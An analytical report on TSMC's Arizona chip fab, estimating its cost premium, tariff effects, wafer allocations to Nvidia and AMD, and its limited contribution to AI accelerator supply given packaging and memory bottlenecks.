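AMD has not announced that it will make any of its Instinct accelerators, which compete with Blackwell, in Arizona. In a March 2025 post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Su wrote that she looked forward to building more of "our highest performance compute and AI chips here in America". "AI chips" could mean Instinct, but it could equally mean EPYC, which AMD also markets for AI. A machine-written news flash on the Chinese site DoNews reports that Su said in December 2026 that the expansion would support American production of both central and graphics processors. That is more specific than "AI chips", but it needs confirmation from a better source and doesn't name a product or year.

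On the day of the Venice announcement, AMD also announced more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwan's chip industry, mainly to expand advanced packaging. It gave no figure for Arizona. The money supports elevated fanout bridge, a technique used in Venice that connects neighboring dies through small bridges. AMD is developing it with the Taiwanese packagers ASE and SPIL, and a third, PTI, has qualified a version on large panels. If TSMC eventually makes Venice dies in Phoenix, they may have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging, as Nvidia's are, unless AMD or its partners set up the same process in America.

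AMD has made one large American purchase, the server company ZT Systems, for $4.9 billion in March 2025. According to TrendForce, which cites Taiwanese press reports, AMD CEO Lisa Su called it a key move for building AI servers in the United States. AMD sold ZT's manufacturing business to Sanmina later that year and kept the design engineers. Sanmina is now one of four manufacturers working on Helios, AMD's rack of Instinct accelerators and Venice processors. Some Helios assembly may well happen in America as a result, but the accelerators would still be imported.

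### What an Arizona chip costs

Su gave the best public estimate of the extra cost in July 2025, when she said chips from Arizona cost "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). She should know, since AMD is a TSMC customer, but the range is wide and now well over a year old.

Chips cost more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan because construction is more expensive, wages are higher, and many chemicals and spare parts come from Asia. TSMC also has to spread the cost of engineers and support facilities over a single working fab in Phoenix, while its Taiwanese sites have several. That part of the extra cost should shrink as more fabs open. The machines are the largest expense in a modern fab, and they cost about the same wherever TSMC installs them, which probably explains why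 the gap isn't wider.

For an accelerator the premium is tiny beside the selling price. The extra cost of the two compute dies is

E = 2 × (W/G) × p

where W is the price of a wafer in Taiwan, G the number of working dies on it and p the premium. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so assume $18,000. If 40 of about 60 dies work, each costs $450 and a pair costs $900. Applying Su's range to the wafer price gives an extra $45 to $180 per accelerator. Huang's $4 million rack works out at about $55,600 for each of its 72 accelerators, including a share of the central processors, networking and cooling. The premium is between 0.08% and 0.32% of that. Even against an assumed $30,000 for the packaged processor alone, it is at most 0.6%.

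Yield could matter more than the premium. If only 27 of the 60 dies worked, as in the weaker of the two example plants earlier, a pair would cost $1,333 at the Taiwanese wafer price. That is $433 more, over twice the increase at the top of Su's range. Nvidia would also have fewer accelerators to sell, which would hurt it much more than the extra $433.

### Why customers pay it

Su's own reason is diversification. A second site protects AMD if an earthquake or power failure stops a fab in Taiwan, and it gives AMD a claim on more capacity. It offers less protection against a blockade or war, because Arizona dies that need packaging in Taiwan would be stuck too. Customers are therefore paying partly for protection they won't have until the dies can be packaged in America.

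Tariffs are the other reason, and they could cost far more than the premium. When AMD announced its Arizona validation in April 2025, the Trump administration was investigating whether chip imports threatened national security, a legal step required before imposing tariffs under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. In January 2026, the administration imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centers, among others. Without an exemption, the duty on a processor valued at $30,000 would be $7,500, more than 40 times the largest premium in the example above.

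The same month, the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal that ties relief from these tariffs to construction. Taiwanese companies pledged $250 billion of direct investment in America. While a Taiwanese chipmaker is building a new American plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. For a plant of 20,000 wafers a month, the limit would be the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterward.

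The allowance depends on what TSMC builds, regardless of whose chips it makes there. Nvidia and AMD could therefore benefit on processors made entirely in Taiwan, so both have reason to support the Phoenix expansion with orders and public praise even if they take few wafers from it. A die made in Arizona may gain nothing, though. After packaging in Taiwan, it comes back as part of an imported processor, and it is unclear whether customs officers would treat that processor as American.

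## How much does Arizona add to the supply of frontier AI computing power?

TSMC's Arizona plant can probably make the dies for 5% to 20% of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. This is a rough estimate, because neither TSMC nor Nvidia has published how many Arizona wafers go to Nvidia. The plant adds a much smaller share to the world's supply of computing power, because packaging and memory limited the number of accelerators in 2025, and Arizona supplied neither.

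### From wafers to accelerators

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly

G = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of a die. The subtraction accounts for the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts each of the two dies in Nvidia's B200, the standard Blackwell data-center processor, at about 800 mm². A 300 mm wafer then holds about 64 dies, enough for 32 processors if they all work. (Allowing for an unusable rim of 3 mm brings the count down to about 61.)

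At a yield of 50%, 1,000 wafers provide enough working dies for 16,000 processors. At 70% they provide enough for about 22,000, and at 90% about 29,000. Epoch's model of the B200 uses a range of 40% to 70%, with 60% as the most likely value, which is enough for about 19,000. Epoch also assumes that between 65% and 95% of processors survive packaging. With a 60% yield and 80% surviving packaging, 1,000 wafers become about 15,400 finished processors, so a line running 1,000 wafers a month would supply about 184,000 a year.

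It is unknown whether Phoenix matches these yields. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC Arizona, said early yields there were about four percentage points above those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. But Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) point out in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that most of the early Arizona output was Apple and AMD dies of around 100 mm², while the Tainan fab was making Nvidia dies of nearly 800 mm². Cassidy's comparison is therefore weak evidence about Blackwell yields. If the yield were 50% in Phoenix and 60% in Taiwan, Nvidia would get one-sixth fewer working processors from each Phoenix wafer than from a Taiwanese one.

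### How many wafers does Nvidia get?

TSMC writes that its Arizona campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, but gives no exact figure or date. Before Nvidia's production began at the first fab, Wccftech cited Nobunaga Chai of Cloud Express, who thought the fab was making 15,000 wafers a month and would soon reach its peak of 24,000. Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle* gives a range of 10,000 to 30,000 for the same fab.

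The plant's profits help narrow down its output. TSMC Arizona made a profit of NT$36.07 billion (roughly $1.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026). Epoch AI estimates the price of a 4-nanometer wafer at about $18,500. At 10,000 wafers a month, six months of sales would come to $1.1 billion, all of which would have to be profit. At 24,000 a month, sales would be about $2.7 billion and the profit margin about 42%. TSMC's overall margin in 2025 was 45%, based on the revenue and net income in the minutes of its annual meeting (TSMC, 2026). Subsidies and higher Arizona prices could distort the comparison, but output above 20,000 wafers a month looks likely.

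A fab running 24,000 wafers a month would have less than 2% of TSMC's total capacity, which TSMC put at more than 17 million wafers in 2025. That total includes a lot of older technology. The fab's output would be about 13% of the roughly 2.2 million wafers that Epoch estimates TSMC shipped that year from the process family that includes N4.

Apple's order of more than 100 million chips in 2026 probably takes up between 40% and 60% of the fab's capacity. If the average chip measures 100 mm² and 90% of them work, a wafer yields about 576 working chips, and the order needs about 14,500 wafers a month. Watch chips are smaller than phone chips, so the average could be nearer 70 mm², and the order would then need about 10,000 wafers a month. AMD, Nvidia and the fab's other customers would share the remaining 9,500 to 14,000 or so.

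The table shows what different allocations to Nvidia would produce in a full year, at a 60% die yield and an 80% packaging yield.

| Nvidia's wafers a month | Finished processors a year | Share of 2026 Blackwell output | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 370,000 | 7% | 0.7 GW |
| 5,000 | 920,000 | 17% | 1.7 GW |
| 10,000 | 1.8 million | 34% | 3.5 GW |

Arizona's share depends on an estimate of total output. According to Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grows from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 a year later. If Nvidia kept its 2025 share of 58.5%, it could finish around 7.6 million accelerators in 2026. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) forecast in April that Blackwell would make up 71% of the year's high-end shipments, which would be about 5.4 million of the 7.6 million. Jensen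 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but Epoch notes that he was counting dies, so the number of processors was three million. Epoch's revenue-based estimate is 2.54 million.

The bottom row of the table is unlikely, because giving Nvidia 10,000 wafers a month would leave little or nothing for AMD and the plant's other customers. Nvidia also probably got less than a full year's output from Arizona in 2026, since the first reports of GB300 silicon from Phoenix came only in July. An allocation to Nvidia of 2,000 to 5,000 wafers a month seems the most reasonable guess, though no public evidence rules out a smaller one.

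Even at 5,000 wafers a month, a year of Arizona dies could fill data centers drawing 1.7 gigawatts. OpenAI's entire computing capacity was an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The Arizona figure is based on a GB300 rack, which draws roughly 135 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator.

### Do these wafers add to the total?

In 2025, wafers made in Arizona mostly replaced wafers that TSMC could have made in Taiwan. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 10% of the world's advanced logic wafers that year, but 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of all high-bandwidth memory. TSMC had plenty of suitable wafer capacity, most of it used for phone and PC chips, and could have moved some of it to Nvidia over time. It couldn't do the same with packaging, because accelerators already used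 nearly all of that capacity.

The tightest limit shifted from CoWoS capacity to HBM during the year. In the first quarter, the four companies used 99% of CoWoS capacity. By the fourth, that had fallen to 84% as TSMC built new lines, but their share of HBM had reached 97%. The remaining 3% was worth about $340 million. A B300, the Blackwell Ultra processor, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, which costs about $4,300 at Epoch's price of $15 a gigabyte. The leftover memory would therefore have been enough for fewer than 80,000 B300s, and some of it had other buyers. A monthly allocation of 5,000 Arizona wafers contains working dies for 96,000 B300s, so one month of output would have used up the whole quarter's spare memory.

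Wafers became scarcer in 2026, which makes the Arizona fab more valuable. TrendForce reported that TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity was falling short of demand from Nvidia, AMD and others. By August, according to its *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), TSMC was on track to reach 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month two to three months early. The Arizona fab can't make these wafers yet, but its N4 wafers could free equipment in Taiwan, some of which TSMC can convert to 3-nanometer production. Arizona may therefore add to the supply of Nvidia's 3-nanometer Rubin chips before it can make them itself.

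Arizona's contribution also depends on what TSMC would have built otherwise. If the company had put the same machines in Tainan, the world would have about as many wafers, perhaps sooner. Arizona raises the total only to the extent that subsidies, tariffs and customers' wish for a second site led TSMC to build more than it would have. There is some evidence that they did. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relays Taiwanese press reports that expansion in Taiwan had not slowed, and that customers had reserved capacity even at the fourth Arizona fab, which is years from opening. However, TSMC's engineers and suppliers can equip only a limited number of fabs at once.

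Electricity also limits how much computing power new chips add. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. If a cloud company has no power for new racks, it can only store extra Blackwells or use them to replace older chips. Replacing older chips adds some computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt, but less than adding racks would.

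### Which accelerators can Arizona make?

The first fab's N4 line suits Blackwell, but the newer accelerators need fabs that aren't running yet.

| Accelerator | Process for compute dies | Arizona fab | Earliest volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra | N4 | First | Since October 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3 | Second | Second half of 2027 |
| AMD MI350 series | N3 | Second | Second half of 2027 |
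| AMD MI455X | N2 | Third | End of the decade |

Except for Blackwell's, these dates show when a suitable production line is due to open, not when a product is planned. AMD has announced no plans to make Instinct chips in Arizona. The MI350 series went on sale in 2025, so AMD would have little reason to qualify it on a new line two years later. It also uses base dies made on a 6-nanometer process, which Phoenix doesn't offer. The MI455X combines 2-nanometer compute dies with 3-nanometer parts, and the second fab could in principle make the 3-nanometer parts first.

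Arizona is likely to remain useful for accelerators one generation old, but less useful for the newest. Rubin's delay helped the plant in 2026 by keeping demand for Blackwell high. As Nvidia's customers move to Rubin, the N4 line will account for a shrinking share of frontier computing power unless the second fab opens on time. Arizona is further behind Taiwan at 2 nanometers. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC planned to start N2 production at five facilities in Taiwan within its first year, and TrendForce expected output to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* calls early 2029 a reasonable date for Arizona's first 2-nanometer line. The whole Arizona site should eventually start at least 100,000 wafers a month, but no date has been announced.

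Taiwanese policy explains part of the gap. Taiwan's government reviews large overseas investments by its chipmakers and keeps the newest processes at home. It used to require the chipmakers' overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. In late 2025, officials described a stricter "N-2" rule that requires overseas fabs to stay two generations behind.

N2 is the newest process in Taiwan, so N3 is one generation behind and N4 is two. The first Arizona fab, which uses N4, therefore complies with the two-generation rule. Whether later fabs comply depends on how officials count generations. If A16 counts as its own generation, N3 will be two behind once TSMC starts A16, and the second fab can open in 2027. If A16 counts as a version of N2, which has the same kind of transistor, N3 won't be two behind until A14 arrives in 2028. A strict reading could therefore delay the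 line that Nvidia needs for Rubin. Taiwan's government has an interest in good relations with Washington and will probably choose the looser reading, but it could use the rule to slow the transfer.

### If shipments from Taiwan stopped

If a blockade or an earthquake halted all chip shipments to and from Taiwan in December 2026, data centers would keep running on the accelerators they had, but deliveries of new ones would continue only until stocks ran out. With older chips intended for China excluded, Epoch's inventory figures for January 2026 suggest that Nvidia held at most about 650,000 finished Blackwells. That is around six weeks of output at the 2026 rate, and some of the stock may have been in Taiwan.

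The Phoenix fab could keep making Blackwell wafers, but nobody could turn them into data-center processors because the packaging lines are in Taiwan. At 5,000 wafers a month, enough working dies for 96,000 processors would accumulate each month. Intel in New Mexico or Amkor in South Korea might eventually package some of them, but redesigning and qualifying the package would probably take many months. Nvidia could also switch the line to single-die products such as the RTX Pro 6000, which need only conventional packaging. The new wafers would take about three months, and the cards would be much worse at running large models.

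Fabrication itself might also be disrupted. Patel and colleagues write that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no facilities in Arizona, and that the fab still relies largely on Asia for supplies and engineering. Local supplies can fail too. In 2025, an outage at a Linde gas plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

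If the same interruption happened in 2029, and Amkor and TSMC had by then opened packaging lines in Arizona that could handle the whole CoWoS sequence, the number of finished accelerators would depend on the capacity of those lines. An Nvidia allocation of 5,000 compute wafers a month needs about 6,000 interposer wafers a month, at 16 processors per interposer wafer. If the new lines could process only 1,000 interposer wafers a month, they could package the equivalent of about 2.5% of Nvidia's estimated output in 2026. That would matter a good deal to a government that needed accelerators for defense, but it would not sustain the growth of the frontier AI companies.

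In an emergency, the US government might also displace Apple's orders and give Nvidia the entire first fab. Its 24,000 wafers a month could in theory supply 4.4 million Blackwells a year. Packaging them would take about 29,000 interposer wafers a month, over 40% of TSMC's worldwide capacity for this packaging at the end of 2025, and nobody has announced anything close to that for Arizona. The memory would still have to come from South Korea or Japan, and a war over Taiwan could easily cut off those supplies too.

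American officials mostly point to how much the country now depends on imported chips. According to TrendForce, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that TSMC's Arizona site met just 7% of American demand for chips, and he blamed overregulation for slow progress. Nvidia argued more broadly in its announcement of the first wafer that Arizona production strengthens the American supply chain and secures the country's leadership in AI. Arizona production does strengthen one step of the chain, wafer fabrication. Because a fab takes years to build, having one before a crisis has some value even if packaging comes later.

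The best-known sceptic is TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who called the American effort "a very expensive exercise in futility". He objected mainly to the cost, having seen TSMC's earlier American fab, WaferTech in Washington State, earn margins 20 to 25% lower than Taiwan's on identical products. Arizona's record profit in 2026 is good evidence against the strongest form of his prediction, although federal grants contributed and profit fell 8.2% in the second quarter. His point about clusters holds up better. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said in 2025 that the company can get anything it needs within an hour in Taiwan. That is far from true in Phoenix.

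The prospect of success in Arizona worries people in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese regard the chip industry as a "silicon shield", meaning that other countries will help defend the island because they depend on its fabs. Patel and colleagues report that both the public and the government fear that moving advanced technology abroad could weaken Taiwan's sovereignty. Investors cited by TrendForce still expect Taiwan to keep about 70% of TSMC's capacity at the most advanced nodes in 2030, with 30% in the United States. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed in September 2025 that America make half of the chips it needs at home, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun replied that Taiwan would not agree to a 50-50 split.
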